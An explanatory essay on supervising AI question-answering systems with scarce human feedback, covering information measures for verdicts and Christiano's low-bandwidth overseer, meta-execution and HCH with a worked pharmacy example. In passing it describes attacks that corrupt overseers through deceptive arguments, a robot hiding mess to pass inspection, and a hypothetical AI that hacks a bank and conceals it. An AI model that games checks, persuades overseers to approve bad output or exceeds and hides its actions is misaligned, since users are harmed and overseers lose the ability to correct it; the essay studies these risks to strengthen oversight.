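# Overseeing AI question answering with limited human feedback

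## Overseers, question-answering systems and feedback channels

An AI question-answering system takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. Most current systems use large language models, programs that developers train first to predict what comes next in huge quantities of text and then to be useful. Their answers are often right but sometimes wrong, and a person without the relevant expertise may not notice the errors. Oversight means judging these answers and acting on the judgments. The systems produce answers much too fast for qualified people to read them all, so the practical question is how much supervision a small amount of human judgment can provide.

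The overseer is the person who supervises the system by making judgments, or a trusted process that stands in for that person. The answerer is the system being supervised. A verdict is the overseer's judgment of one answer, usually yes (acceptable) or no. A feedback channel carries the overseer's judgments to the answerer or its developers, and can be as simple as thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

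Take a medicines helpline. People type in questions about missed doses, side effects and which tablets they can safely combine, and an AI system answers 10,000 of them a day. One pharmacist oversees it and can return 100 yes-no verdicts a day. The helpline and its figures are invented, though the idea is not far-fetched: Elangovan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Development and evaluation of a lightweight large language model chatbot*, describe a system for medication enquiries. Services that human experts run are far smaller. The pharmacist-led service in *Evaluating the Utility of a Statewide Pharmacist-Led Psychotropic Medicines Information Service* responded to 266 enquiries in the whole of 2024. The hospital centre in *Clinical‐Pharmacological Drug Information Center of Hannover Medical School* received 438 between April 2022 and December 2024, and the call centre in *Enhancing medication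 literacy through a telepharmacy call center in Israel* took 1,542 over its whole operation. Together that makes 2,246, less than a quarter of one day's work for the imaginary system. (The counts depend on how many people asked as well as on how fast experts work, so they give a sense of scale and not a ceiling.)

### Oversight in training and in use

The pharmacist's verdicts can serve two purposes, one of which is to train the answerer. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, list labels, reward signals and critiques as the forms such supervision takes. Developers collect the verdicts and adjust the answerer so that answers like the approved ones become more likely. A verdict is still useful a week after the patient has left, because it is meant to affect thousands of later answers that the pharmacist will never see. A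 mistaken verdict affects those answers too.

When the system is in use, each verdict applies to one answer, which the pharmacist must accept, reject or correct before the patient acts on it. This work fits the definition of human oversight in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as requiring that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. A reviewer's presence alone does not meet that standard. *READY or Not* (2026) also warns that mandatory oversight can give false assurance when reviewers cannot check the output.

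While the helpline is in use, the pharmacist reviews only 100 of its 10,000 answers. The other 9,900 go out unreviewed, unless the pharmacist sees something bad enough to shut the whole service down. A bare "no" from the pharmacist is enough to hold back a dangerous answer, but the patient then has no answer until someone writes a better one. In training, a bare "no" marks an answer down, but the developers don't learn which sentence was at fault.

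Developers can also use the record of which answers reviewers accepted and rejected to train the system. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if tired reviewers approve answers without checking them properly, the next version will learn from those approvals.

The overseer does not have to be a person at every step. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) starts from the premise that human oversight will be too expensive to apply to every action in training, and even more so in deployment. It discusses using a cheaper AI model to grade answers during training or monitor them in use. Such a model can cover all 10,000 answers. However, it will usually be less accurate than the expensive oversight it replaces and weaker than the system it watches, so someone still has to supervise it, and the pharmacist can still give only a hundred verdicts.

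### How much the overseer can read, and how much the overseer can say

"Bandwidth" means how much information a channel carries. In oversight, people use the word in two easily confused senses: how much of the question, answer and supporting evidence the overseer can take in before judging, and how much the overseer's message can convey afterward.

These limits are independent. One pharmacist might spend an hour on a single answer, with access to the patient's full medication list and the research literature, but be able to respond only by pressing one of two buttons, which can't convey most of what the pharmacist has worked out. Another might be free to write a page in reply but see only the name of a drug and a dose, and so have little to write.

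William Saunders introduced the terms "high-bandwidth" and "low-bandwidth" oversight in 2018 in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. He presented the distinction as his own, possibly mistaken, reading of proposals by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In those proposals, an overseer solves problems with the help of machine-learned assistants, and training then produces a system that does what the overseer would want. Saunders's high-bandwidth overseer is a person who has between 15 minutes and a day to look at as much of an input as time allows. His low-bandwidth overseer may read only inputs from a limited, finite set.

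Both of Saunders's labels describe how much an overseer reads. The helpline pharmacist, who reads whole answers and replies with a yes or a no, has a narrow feedback channel but is not a low-bandwidth overseer in his sense. The two problems need different remedies. A form with room for comments lets an overseer give more feedback, but it doesn't help one who cannot get through the material.

### Measuring a message in bits

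The standard way to measure what a message can carry comes from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. Shannon, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, set the meaning of messages aside and counted how many different messages the sender could have chosen. If there are k possibilities, all equally likely, then choosing one of them conveys

$$I = \log_2 k \text{ bits.}$$

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely alternatives. Shannon's example is a relay with two stable positions. Each doubling of the number of possible messages adds one bit, so a choice among four options carries two bits, and a digit from a ten-position wheel carries about 3.32.

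The information in a written correction is harder to measure, because the possible sentences are too many to list and far from equally likely. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each character would carry about 4.8 bits. English is much more predictable than that. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) put the figure at roughly 1 bit per character, an estimate that goes back to Shannon's experiments and is supported by measurements with language models. At that rate, a correction of 300 characters, or two or three sentences, carries about 300 bits. This is probably an overestimate, since a reader who can see the faulty answer can guess a good part of the correction.

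| Message | Possible messages | Bits per message | Bits in 100 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-no verdict | 2 | 1 | 100 |
| Choice among four options | 4 | 2 | 200 |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 10 | 3.32 | 332 |
| Written correction, 300 characters | Too many to list | About 300 | About 30,000 |

The capacity of a channel is the rate at which it can carry bits. For a channel without errors Shannon defined it as

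$$C = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{\log_2 N(T)}{T},$$

where N(T) is the number of different signals that the channel allows in a time T. A hundred yes-no verdicts can form 2<sup>100</sup> different sequences, so the pharmacist's channel has a capacity of 100 bits a day. At one bit per character, a full year of verdicts carries at most as much as 36,500 characters of English, or about a dozen pages.

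Comparing written corrections with clicks is fairer per unit of time, because a correction takes longer. If it takes ten times as long, the pharmacist returns ten corrections a day instead of a hundred verdicts, but the corrections still carry about 3,000 bits, thirty times as much. Some of those bits reflect the choice of wording rather than medical facts, because Shannon's measure includes both. A developer who only wants to know whether an answer was safe may therefore get more use from a hundred clicks than from ten written corrections. Corrections also require more knowledge, because an overseer can recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one.

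Capacity is a maximum, and actual verdicts usually fall short of it. A verdict is worth a full bit only if yes and no are equally likely beforehand. If the pharmacist approves a fraction p of the answers, and nothing else helps to predict which, the average information in a verdict is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

With p = 0.95 this comes to about 0.29 bits per verdict, so the day's hundred verdicts carry 29 bits rather than 100. A "no" conveys 4.3 bits because it is rare, and an expected "yes" only 0.07. Someone who scores answers from 1 to 10 may also convey less than the scale allows, because they may be using fewer than ten grades. In classic experiments on pitch, listeners could reliably tell apart only about six tones, or 2.5 bits, however many the experimenters played.

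Experts can also give partial feedback. A specialist who cannot pick the right answer from four candidates may still be sure that a particular one is wrong. Ruling it out leaves three possibilities and provides log<sub>2</sub>(4/3), or 0.42 bits, of information. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) presents a method that uses such judgments for tasks that exceed any single expert's ability. It combines many of them with a small number of ordinary labels to estimate how well an AI system performs.

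Suppose exactly one of the day's 10,000 answers is dangerous. Identifying it takes log<sub>2</sub> 10,000, or 13.3 bits, and the pharmacist has 100 available. Fourteen yes-no replies would be enough if each one settled which half of the remaining answers contained the dangerous one. But the pharmacist might have to read 5,000 answers to give the first reply. In this case the pharmacist is limited by how many answers they can read, since the feedback channel has more capacity than they need.

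### Why the channels are thin

Expert time is the most obvious reason. If a careful check takes four minutes, 100 verdicts take six hours and forty minutes, and covering the whole day's output would take a hundred pharmacists. Just reading the answers would take too long. Bowman and colleagues say a story of about 5,000 words ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. If the helpline's answers average 150 words, a day's answers total 1.5 million words and would take 75 to 150 hours to read at that pace, not counting time to look up drug interactions. The pharmacist can't simply hurry, either. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve.

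The number of AI answers may well limit human oversight before their difficulty does. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI-written research and code threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output exceeds expert understanding. In the leading open-source AI projects they analysed, code output rose while human review comments per line fell. The argument carries over easily to medical advice. A competent pharmacist can judge most individual answers about a missed dose, but nobody can judge 10,000 of them in a day.

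More time helps the pharmacist check long answers, but it doesn't reliably help with difficult ones. Bowman and colleagues give the example of medical advice, where a language model has memorised far more medical research than any one clinician, along with much that is out of date or debunked. An answer about an unusual combination of drugs may rest on studies the pharmacist has never read. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats this difficulty as a fundamental limit, because people can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and extended time.

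The remaining reason is security. Designers may deliberately keep some inputs from an overseer because they might be misleading. Saunders describes the extreme case, an "attack" that corrupts an overseer through, say, a deceptive argument or blackmail. A milder, everyday case at the helpline is a wrong answer written in confident prose with several citations. Mitchell and colleagues report from earlier studies that people tend to take both the confident prose and the citations as signs of accuracy.

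Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight, a term they use in two ways. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early statement of the problem, concerns a limited budget for oversight. Its example is an office-cleaning robot. The ideal training signal would be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but no one has time to do that for every training example, so developers use quicker substitutes, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot can pass that test by hiding the mess under the rug. In one framework proposed in the paper, the learner sees its reward on only a small fraction of occasions, but its performance on all of them counts. The helpline is in nearly the same position, since it gets verdicts on one per cent of its answers but patients rely on all of them.

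Later definitions emphasize ability. Bowman and colleagues define scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the field's aim as developing protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists two difficulties, the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people have to evaluate. These can occur separately. A helpline that handled only simple questions could still produce more answers than people had time to check, while an expert with plenty of time might be unable to judge a single obscure answer. Methods for addressing either difficulty are still largely confined to research. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable-oversight protocols in production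 to supervise systems more capable than their overseers.

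## Limiting what the overseer reads

The idea of a low-bandwidth overseer goes back to proposals that Christiano made from 2016 onward. He wanted to protect the overseer from attacks, and he counted as an attack any series of messages that makes an agent stop being "corrigible". A corrigible agent is honest with whoever it is talking to, volunteers useful information and follows instructions.

At the helpline, an attack might be a long, well-sourced answer that convinces the pharmacist that patients do better when nobody tells them about side effects. Training increases the danger, because a system that closely imitates the pharmacist will be misled by the same arguments. If developers instead train a system hard to win the pharmacist's approval, it may find such an argument without anyone planning it, because the argument wins approval.

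### Random lapses and attacks

Some failures have little to do with the input. Christiano, for example, imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Working in a team can make failure more likely. If ten people each fail one time in a hundred, and a single failure spoils the result, the team fails nearly one time in ten. Reliability amplification is the problem of combining mostly reliable agents into a group that fails less often than any of its members.

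Christiano's scheme for this is a vote among three agents drawn at random. They discuss a decision and each propose an action. Each agent then marks every proposal it approves of, and the group picks at random among the most approved. Suppose each agent is bad with a small probability ε. The probability that at least two of the three are bad is about 3ε². The probability that exactly one is bad is about 3ε, and picking at random among the three proposals would then select the bad one a third of the time. That gives a failure rate of about ε, the same as for one agent working alone, so the vote helps only if the good agents can recognise good proposals more often than chance.

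If a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and agents with different good answers can't recognise each other, the failure rate stays at one per cent however many agents vote. A bad agent that is much cleverer than the others can also sway the discussion.

The scheme depends on different agents making mistakes at different times. An attack works on all of them at once, so ten pharmacists who read the same misleading answer may all approve it, and adding ten more doesn't help. Christiano uses the term "security amplification" for the separate problem of combining agents into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members.

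### The argument for simple questions

His solution is to make sure that nobody in the group ever reads anything complicated enough to contain an attack. Suppose there is some measure of how complex a question is. Let k<sub>A</sub> be the complexity of the simplest attack on a single person, and let k<sub>0</sub> be the complexity below which questions no longer break down into simpler ones. The argument then runs as follows:

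1. Any question more complex than k<sub>0</sub> can be answered by way of subquestions that are all simpler than it is.
2. Questions of complexity k<sub>0</sub> or less are safe, which means that k<sub>0</sub> is lower than k<sub>A</sub>.
3. When a question of complexity k<sub>A</sub> or more arrives, the group keeps splitting it until every piece is below k<sub>A</sub>. No member reads an attack.
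4. The simplest attack on the group is therefore more complex than the simplest attack on a person.
5. A larger group, whose members are themselves groups of this kind, is harder still to attack. After enough rounds, no attack remains that anyone could feasibly find.

The question has to be split up without anyone reading all of it first. In Christiano's procedure for this, called meta-execution, copies of the overseer pass material to one another unread, and each copy looks at only a small part.

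One of Christiano's examples is an agent that fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". If separate copies of the agent each read one word, none of them reads the whole phrase. An attacker would then have to cause some copy to produce the phrase in the course of its own work, and the copies can make that difficult by randomly varying their wording. He concedes that the method probably couldn't save an agent that failed on a common phrase such as "one more".

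A persuasive false argument is harder to neutralize than a phrase, because somebody must eventually judge whether the conclusion follows. Christiano hopes that the group can judge this in abstract steps, and then examine those steps in the same way. He admits that an argument might pass examination at every level. If so, attacking the group would be no harder than finding that argument, however many rounds were added. But he could not construct a plausible example, and he wondered whether an argument that survived so much scrutiny should be called misleading. In a later note he wrote that meta-execution cannot work on its own, but he still found the general approach plausible.

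Safe members can also make up an unsafe group. Suppose one member answers "What does the user want?" and another, given that answer, works out "What behaviour is best according to those values?" Each question is innocent, but together they make a system that pursues an approximate picture of the user's wishes as if it were exact, and such a system has no reason to accept correction. In the discussion of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), an essay by the computer engineer Wei Dai, Christiano proposed asking instead what the system should do given that this is its best guess about the user's values, which leaves room for checking with the user. Both Wei Dai and Saunders had misunderstood the original example, which suggests how hard it would be to write such rules for thousands of people to follow.

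### Measuring complexity

Christiano proposed a definition of complexity that makes the first step of the argument something one can calculate. Imagine a well-meaning person who picks questions at random by a mixture of methods. Sometimes they type random characters, sometimes they think of an event in their life and ask about it, and sometimes they divide all possible questions into branches and flip a coin at each fork. Let µ(Q) be the probability that this process produces the question Q. The complexity of Q is

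$$k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q).$$

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. A question that comes up about once in a thousand draws has a complexity of 10 bits, and one that comes up about once in a million has 20. The measure therefore depends on how rare a question is, and length matters only because most long questions are rare.

Half of the time, the imaginary person uses a particular method: pick a random question, then take one of the subquestions that arise in answering it. This gives subquestions a head start. Suppose that Q′ is a subquestion of several parent questions Q<sub>1</sub>, Q<sub>2</sub> and so on, and that each parent has N subquestions. The process picks the parent Q<sub>i</sub> with probability µ(Q<sub>i</sub>), then picks Q′ from its subquestions with probability 1/N, and does this half the time. So

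$$\mu(Q') \ge \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \mu(Q_i).$$

Q′ is simpler than a given parent Q when µ(Q′) is greater than µ(Q), and this is certain to hold if

$$\frac{\mu(Q)}{\sum_i \mu(Q_i)} < \frac{1}{2N}.$$

The left-hand side is the chance of guessing the parent correctly from the subquestion alone. With 16 subquestions per question, that chance must be below 1 in 32. Since log<sub>2</sub> 32 is 5, each subquestion must discard about 5 bits of information about its parent.

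"When did this event happen?" easily meets the condition, because it could arise from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the consequences of the Spanish flu. At the helpline, "Does ibuprofen affect blood clotting?" might come from a patient who is about to lose a tooth, or from thousands of others. But a subquestion that repeats the patient's age, kidney function and full list of tablets fails the condition, because a reader could guess where it came from. Splitting a question into more subquestions makes the condition stricter. With 1,024 subquestions per question, each would have to discard 11 bits.

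Any subquestion that meets the condition is simpler, but so are some that don't meet it. For example, a very ordinary question can be likely under the person's other methods even if it never arises as part of something larger.

Christiano wrote that this definition could not be the right one and that he expected a better one to turn up. He thought an important missing ingredient was a way of splitting questions so that the network linking them to their subquestions is a "small set expander", meaning that any small group of questions has many links to questions outside the group. Without something like that, a small family of dangerous questions might keep leading back to one another. No theorem here proves that real questions become simpler at each step when real people split them.

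### How many inputs are safe

The second step of the argument, that simple questions are safe, depends on how much it takes to corrupt a person. Christiano had in mind a thoughtful AI researcher or futurist who knows about every risk anyone has thought of. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10<sup>8</sup> randomly chosen questions (about 27 bits on his measure) would not include an attack on such a person, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of numbers like 10<sup>30</sup> (about 100 bits). He did not know where in between the attacks would begin.

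He was counting random draws, while Saunders uses the same figures for the size of the set that an overseer may read. The two uses are consistent because probabilities add up to at most one, so no more than 10<sup>8</sup> different questions can each have a probability of 10<sup>−8</sup> or higher.

*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* shows how little an overseer could read by converting these sizes into familiar material. Its estimate of 10 to 38 words of ordinary English looks too high, since it implies only about 2.6 bits per word. At one bit per character, the rate used earlier for written corrections, the same range covers about 5 to 17 words.

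| Material | 10<sup>8</sup> possible inputs | 10<sup>30</sup> possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Random lowercase letters | 5 | 20 |
| Arbitrary words from a list of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Words of ordinary English, Saunders's estimate | 10 | 38 |
| Words of ordinary English, at one bit per character | About 5 | About 17 |

The helpline's answers average 150 words, or about 900 bits, so the pharmacist could not read even one under either limit. At the same rate, the 35-character question "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" is about 35 bits, which exceeds the lower limit, though its true complexity is probably less because pharmacists hear it so often. Under limits this tight, the pharmacist would only ever read fragments of patients' questions.

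Christiano also estimated what it would take to look for attacks directly. One person who writes a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people would need 50 years to write 10<sup>8</sup> questions. But he suspected that people trying to find attacks would come across them 10 to 1,000 times as often as a random process would. That shortens the search to between five years and less than three weeks, which is why he considered the lower figure easy to test. The same team could not test the higher figure, because even with the thousandfold advantage, covering the equivalent of 10<sup>30</sup> random questions would take about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> years.

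He expected such a search to find nothing against a careful overseer, and thought that if it did find something, one could probably strengthen the overseer against it. He acknowledged that all of these numbers, including the searchers' advantage, were guesses. A search would also find only the attacks that the searchers could think of. They might share a blind spot with the overseer, and an attacker who didn't share it could choose questions that exploit it instead of drawing them at random.

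### Replacing the person with a lookup table

If an overseer can receive only a finite number of different inputs, someone could record the overseer's response to each one in advance, and the system could then look up the responses without involving the person. At 30 seconds each, recording 10<sup>8</sup> responses would take about 400 years of full-time work, which a large organisation could manage. For 10<sup>30</sup> responses, the table could be built only in principle, but Saunders's point still applies: anyone who doubts that huge numbers of lookups could accomplish a task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could, however many copies work together.

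Christiano describes his overseer as "impoverished", able to respond only to the billion or so most common questions, and he accepts that the system will lose some skills that depend on seeing a whole task, such as translating a sentence well. His main concern is whether such an overseer is still "universal", meaning that enough copies of it, given access to outside knowledge, could together reason about anything. If so, the table would be a small core from which people could build arbitrarily sophisticated reasoning. He put the chance that researchers would understand this core explicitly at about 50 per cent, if the approach works at all. Otherwise it would be a messy core that the system had learned from people.

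Saunders later set out three pictures of the people inside such a system. Each gives a different reason to trust it.

In the picture Saunders calls Mechanical Turk, after Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, a worker named Bob receives a question of reasonable length in ordinary language. He thinks for a short time, sends subquestions to other workers and turns their replies into an answer. The argument for trusting the system is that Bob means well, thinks in human concepts and has to write to his colleagues in language other people can monitor. Saunders finds this insufficient because well-meaning workers could still hand control to some unsafe process, by accident or on purpose, and he would find it hard to trust the system as it grew.

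In the Lookup Table picture, there is no Bob, and Alice leads a team of safety researchers who write down 100 million questions that they claim capture all human reasoning. For each question, they specify the subquestions to ask and write simple code to combine the answers. Trust now depends on what the team members know about AI safety, what they can prove about the system, and how it performs in demonstrations.

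Alice's team could instead write an Overseer's Manual that explains how to split questions safely, and hire Bob to apply it. Bob is then a compressed version of the table. Saunders compares him to a translator. Nobody could write out the German for every possible ten-word English sentence, but people can learn to translate any one of them. The team studies how people like Bob behave after reading the manual and monitors the quality of his work. They trust him mainly because of this preparation, though his good character also helps.

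For the helpline, this is the difference between relying on a conscientious pharmacist and relying on whoever wrote the pharmacy's procedures. With inputs as small as Christiano's, Bob sees too little to exercise much judgment, so the Mechanical Turk picture describes the design less well than the other two. Someone who accepts the low-bandwidth design because it keeps a human in charge has the Mechanical Turk picture in mind.

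### What the designers must work out beforehand

Wei Dai pointed out that this loses part of the appeal of Christiano's approach. An AI system was supposed to learn to reason in ways people endorse, so that researchers would not have to notice and formally solve every critical problem of reasoning before building it. If Bob only unpacks a table that Alice's team has compiled, the team must again solve those problems in advance.

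Saunders partly agreed, since a table needs some way to correct every mistake that reasoning can fall into, and that may take a lot of resources. He still expected this to be easier than designing an ideal reasoner mathematically, because a table can be enormous and redundant. The team could add misspelled versions of every question and a thousand questions that serve only to reveal that something has gone wrong. A person with a manual can also notice things that the table's compilers missed, though someone who reads only a few words at a time will not notice many.

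*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* says that before starting, the designers would have to know how to split tasks into tiny pieces without losing either competence or cooperation, which requires a clearer definition of cooperation than anyone had. They would also have to understand how people make progress on philosophical questions well enough to write down a procedure for it. An overseer who reads freely could put off some of this work, because someone with a good summary of a difficult decision may choose sensibly without any theory of decision-making. Saunders describes the low-bandwidth version as people working out how to reason explicitly and the AI then learning from that explicit reasoning, which is very different from an AI that learns to reason from humans. Working through the distinction made him more nervous about Christiano's approach.

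In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai extends the objection to cooperation. To be helpful, a person builds a picture of the user, uses it to interpret the request, and weighs the request against the user's other interests. People can do this but mostly cannot explain how, so the skill may disappear when they see only fragments. Wei Dai expects an overseer trained this way to be too literal and to lack common sense. If the designers wrote instructions to make up for the loss, they would turn people into "human transistors", carrying out an algorithm that the designers might as well run on a computer.

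Christiano gave two reasons for keeping the method. The first, which he thought more important, is that an algorithm might give the right answers but run far too slowly to be useful, and repeated rounds of amplification and training could produce a fast approximation of it. The second is that people can express much more than hand-written code, even when they read only very small inputs. Wei Dai pointed out that the first reason applies equally well with no human in the system, which makes it the weaker defence of human oversight. Christiano agreed that an algorithm could take the person's place.

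He also conceded that a small core of reasoning could not reliably detect ambiguities and errors. He hoped the core would at least avoid working against the user, and would become more competent as more copies worked together. He called the essay a reasonable but not decisive objection. Saunders thought the fair test was whether a community of researchers with plenty of time could train someone to spot an ambiguity with the help of assistants, rather than whether one person could spot it in 15 minutes. He was unsure whether any size of input would leave the overseer both safe enough and capable enough.

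### Seeing less and detecting less

Restricting what each overseer reads protects that overseer, but an attack may target the group's behaviour. One critic argued that a system flexible enough to answer general questions is probably flexible enough to carry out any computation, given a suitable input. In return-oriented programming, a computer security attack, intruders who cannot alter a program's code control it by choosing the order in which it runs its own harmless fragments. Similarly, a crafted question might steer a thousand cooperative overseers into producing a harmful answer, even if none of them reads anything improper.

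Saunders added that if such inputs exist, the system needs to recognise and avoid them, and people who see less of the input are less able to do so. The design therefore makes each member more secure but may make the group less secure.

The loss can occur without an attacker. Suppose a patient mentions in the first line of a long message that she takes warfarin, and asks in the last line how much ibuprofen she can take for her back. The combination can cause serious bleeding. A pharmacist who reads the whole message will see the danger. But an overseer who reads only the last line sees a routine question about dosage, and the one who reads the first line sees no question. The group will catch the problem only if someone foresaw the need to ask about other medicines and made that part of the procedure.

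A reader of *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* suggested combining the two kinds of overseer. People who read freely would design the low-bandwidth overseer and then stop, so an attack would have less time to reach them. For example, a tree of 10<sup>20</sup> such people might be very likely to suffer a security failure, while a tree of 10<sup>15</sup> might be safe and still large enough to design the overseer. One worry raised in the same discussion was that if the designers were already corrupt, their design could contain the attack, and whoever inspected the design would then read it.

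Even a secure system might go unused if it performed much worse than its rivals. One researcher who worked on related proposals thought a low-bandwidth overseer was unlikely to be competitive, and preferred to filter out strange inputs and then let the overseer read freely. Christiano wanted safe counterparts to particular training techniques, and did not claim that his system would match every human skill. He expected it to get missing knowledge from outside sources, including human experts. Wei Dai thought that consulting experts would bring back the original problem. An attack could corrupt experts who see whole problems and reach the system through them, while experts who see only fragments cannot pass on most of what they know.

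Christiano suggested that experiments could settle much of this, since people can play the overseers without any advanced AI. After trying meta-execution in a programming project, he was more optimistic about breaking up reasoning, though unsure whether it was practical. He also expected that, even if the method worked, it would be hard to tell whether it had made a system more secure.

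## Splitting a question into pieces small enough to check

People who each read only fragments need a way to produce whole answers together. In 2016, Christiano described an imaginary arrangement that models this. A man named Hugh answers questions with the help of a machine, which answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. In effect, Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called the arrangement HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and considered it the best precise definition available of a person's enlightened judgment.

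Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* illustrates the idea with a multiplication problem. (Ought is a non-profit research organisation that tested many of these ideas on people.) A worker who has to find 351 × 5,019 can ask one copy for 300 × 5,019 and another for 50 × 5,019, and add the replies to 5,019 to get 1,761,669. Any copy who finds the work too hard can split it again. Each worker has 15 minutes, and the whole group has a limited number of calls.

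Even a finite tree of workers soon becomes very large. If everyone above the bottom level asks b subquestions, and the tree extends d levels below the top, the number of workers is

$$1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^d = \frac{b^{d+1}-1}{b-1}.$$

With four subquestions per question and five levels of splitting, answering one question takes 1,365 workers, or about 341 hours of work at 15 minutes each. The helpline gets 10,000 questions a day, so the plan was to train a model to predict what the group would answer, give people that model as an assistant so that they could handle harder questions, and train the next model on the results. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed this for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. The learning algorithm limits how capable the trained system can be, and Christiano did not know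 whether the system would reach that limit.

### Passing material along unread

In the multiplication example, workers write out everything they want a colleague to know. That fails with a list of a million names to sort, because nobody can read the list in 15 minutes. Ought solves this with pointers, which are labels for material kept elsewhere. A worker can open a pointer to see the material, or include it unopened in a question for someone else. For example, a worker can ask "What is [1] times [2]?" without knowing either number.

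Meta-execution hides the question behind a pointer. The designers ask a group of workers what someone who received [question] should do, and the workers can unfold the text a little at a time. One pointer leads to the first word and another to the remaining words, and a word can unfold into letters in the same way. Christiano's version sets a budget, for example a billion operations. Opening a pointer or sending a message uses one operation, and workers who delegate a task pass on part of their budget. If necessary, the steps can be as small as yes-no questions. For example, someone reading a number can ask whether it is zero, and then whether it is even or odd.

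### A helpline question worked to its leaves

The patient on warfarin who asks about ibuprofen begins her message "I have been on warfarin since March", continues with several lines about gardening and a bad night's sleep, and ends "How much ibuprofen can I take for my back?" The table shows one way to split the work for this message, with pointers in square brackets. It omits line readers who find nothing relevant.

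| Overseer | What the overseer reads | What the overseer does | What the overseer returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | "What should the helpline reply to [message]?" | Questions the request finder, medicines finder, interaction checker and reply writer | [reply], unopened |
| Request finder | "What does [message] ask for?" | Sends each line, unopened, to a line reader | [medicine wanted] |
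| Reader of the last line | "How much ibuprofen can I take for my back?" | Answers directly | "A dose of ibuprofen" |
| Medicines finder | "What does the writer of [message] already take?" | Sends each line, unopened, to a line reader | [medicines taken] |
| Reader of the first line | "I have been on warfarin since March" | Answers directly | "Warfarin" |
| Interaction checker | "Is it safe to add ibuprofen to warfarin?" | Consults a reference work | "No, it can cause serious bleeding" |
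| Reply writer | "What do we tell someone who wants ibuprofen but cannot safely take it?" | Answers directly | "Do not take ibuprofen. Ask your pharmacist which painkiller is safe for you." |

Nobody reads the whole message, and the interaction checker doesn't know that the patient has a bad back. Even these single lines exceed the lower of Christiano's two limits, so the group would have to split them too.

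A record of the tree could be very useful to a pharmacist who can give only a few verdicts. If the final reply is wrong, the pharmacist can look at the answers just below it, find a wrong one, and follow it down the tree. In the tree of 1,365 workers, that means judging at most 20 intermediate answers, four at each of five levels. But the pharmacist has to recognise a wrong intermediate answer on sight. Wei Dai raised this difficulty about translation. A person debugging translation software can sense that something is wrong with a half-finished result, but overseers who see only fragments cannot.

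### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

Suppose the message instead begins "My husband has been on warfarin for years", and the next line is "In March the doctor put me on the same thing." The reader of the first line correctly reports that the patient's husband takes warfarin, and the reader of the second correctly reports that the line names no medicine. The medicines finder then concludes that the patient takes nothing, and the helpline tells her how much ibuprofen to take. Someone who read both lines together would have understood that she takes warfarin too.

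Wei Dai's objection in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* starts with the example of translation. An expert translator cannot write down most of what she knows. Her knowledge is more like the connection weights in a neural network, and she can use it only when she sees the kind of input she learned from, a sentence in its context. If she sees only a few words at a time, much of her skill goes unused.

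He argues that splitting up a request draws on the same kind of unstated knowledge, so he expects overseers who see only fragments to be too literal and to misjudge what the user wants. They will often not notice their misreadings, because noticing that a sentence has a second meaning takes a good grasp of the language.

Christiano had already accepted this loss. In *Universality and security amplification*, he notes that after enough rounds the group might know no French and be able only to recommend a dictionary. He hoped the group could build up the missing knowledge from outside sources.

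Wei Dai doubted that this left the group with much to do. If its members contribute only literal-minded steps and the real knowledge comes from outside, developers could apply ordinary machine learning to the outside sources directly.

Christiano was more hopeful about translation itself, and sketched a method. The group tries every way of dividing a sentence in two, lists plausible meanings for each half, and asks which combinations make sense. Wei Dai gave him a subtly ambiguous sentence about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still. The sketch produced one reading, and Christiano said the group would have to go much deeper to find the other, perhaps by searching a large database for similar phrases. Working through the whole tree of subquestions would be exponentially slow. The group would also rely on explicit linguistics, which Wei Dai suspected was harder for a machine to learn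 than translation.

### Failing to understand and failing to help

Christiano's main reply was that a misunderstanding is a different kind of failure from disloyalty. In Wei Dai's example, a user asks an AI system to make some money, and the system hacks into a bank undetected because it doesn't know the user would think this wrong. Christiano considered this a failure of competence. It would be a failure of corrigibility if the system hid the hack because it knew the user would object, or if it cut back the usual ways of keeping people informed. He thought designers had a better chance of preventing failures of corrigibility because the system has to do something active to cause them.

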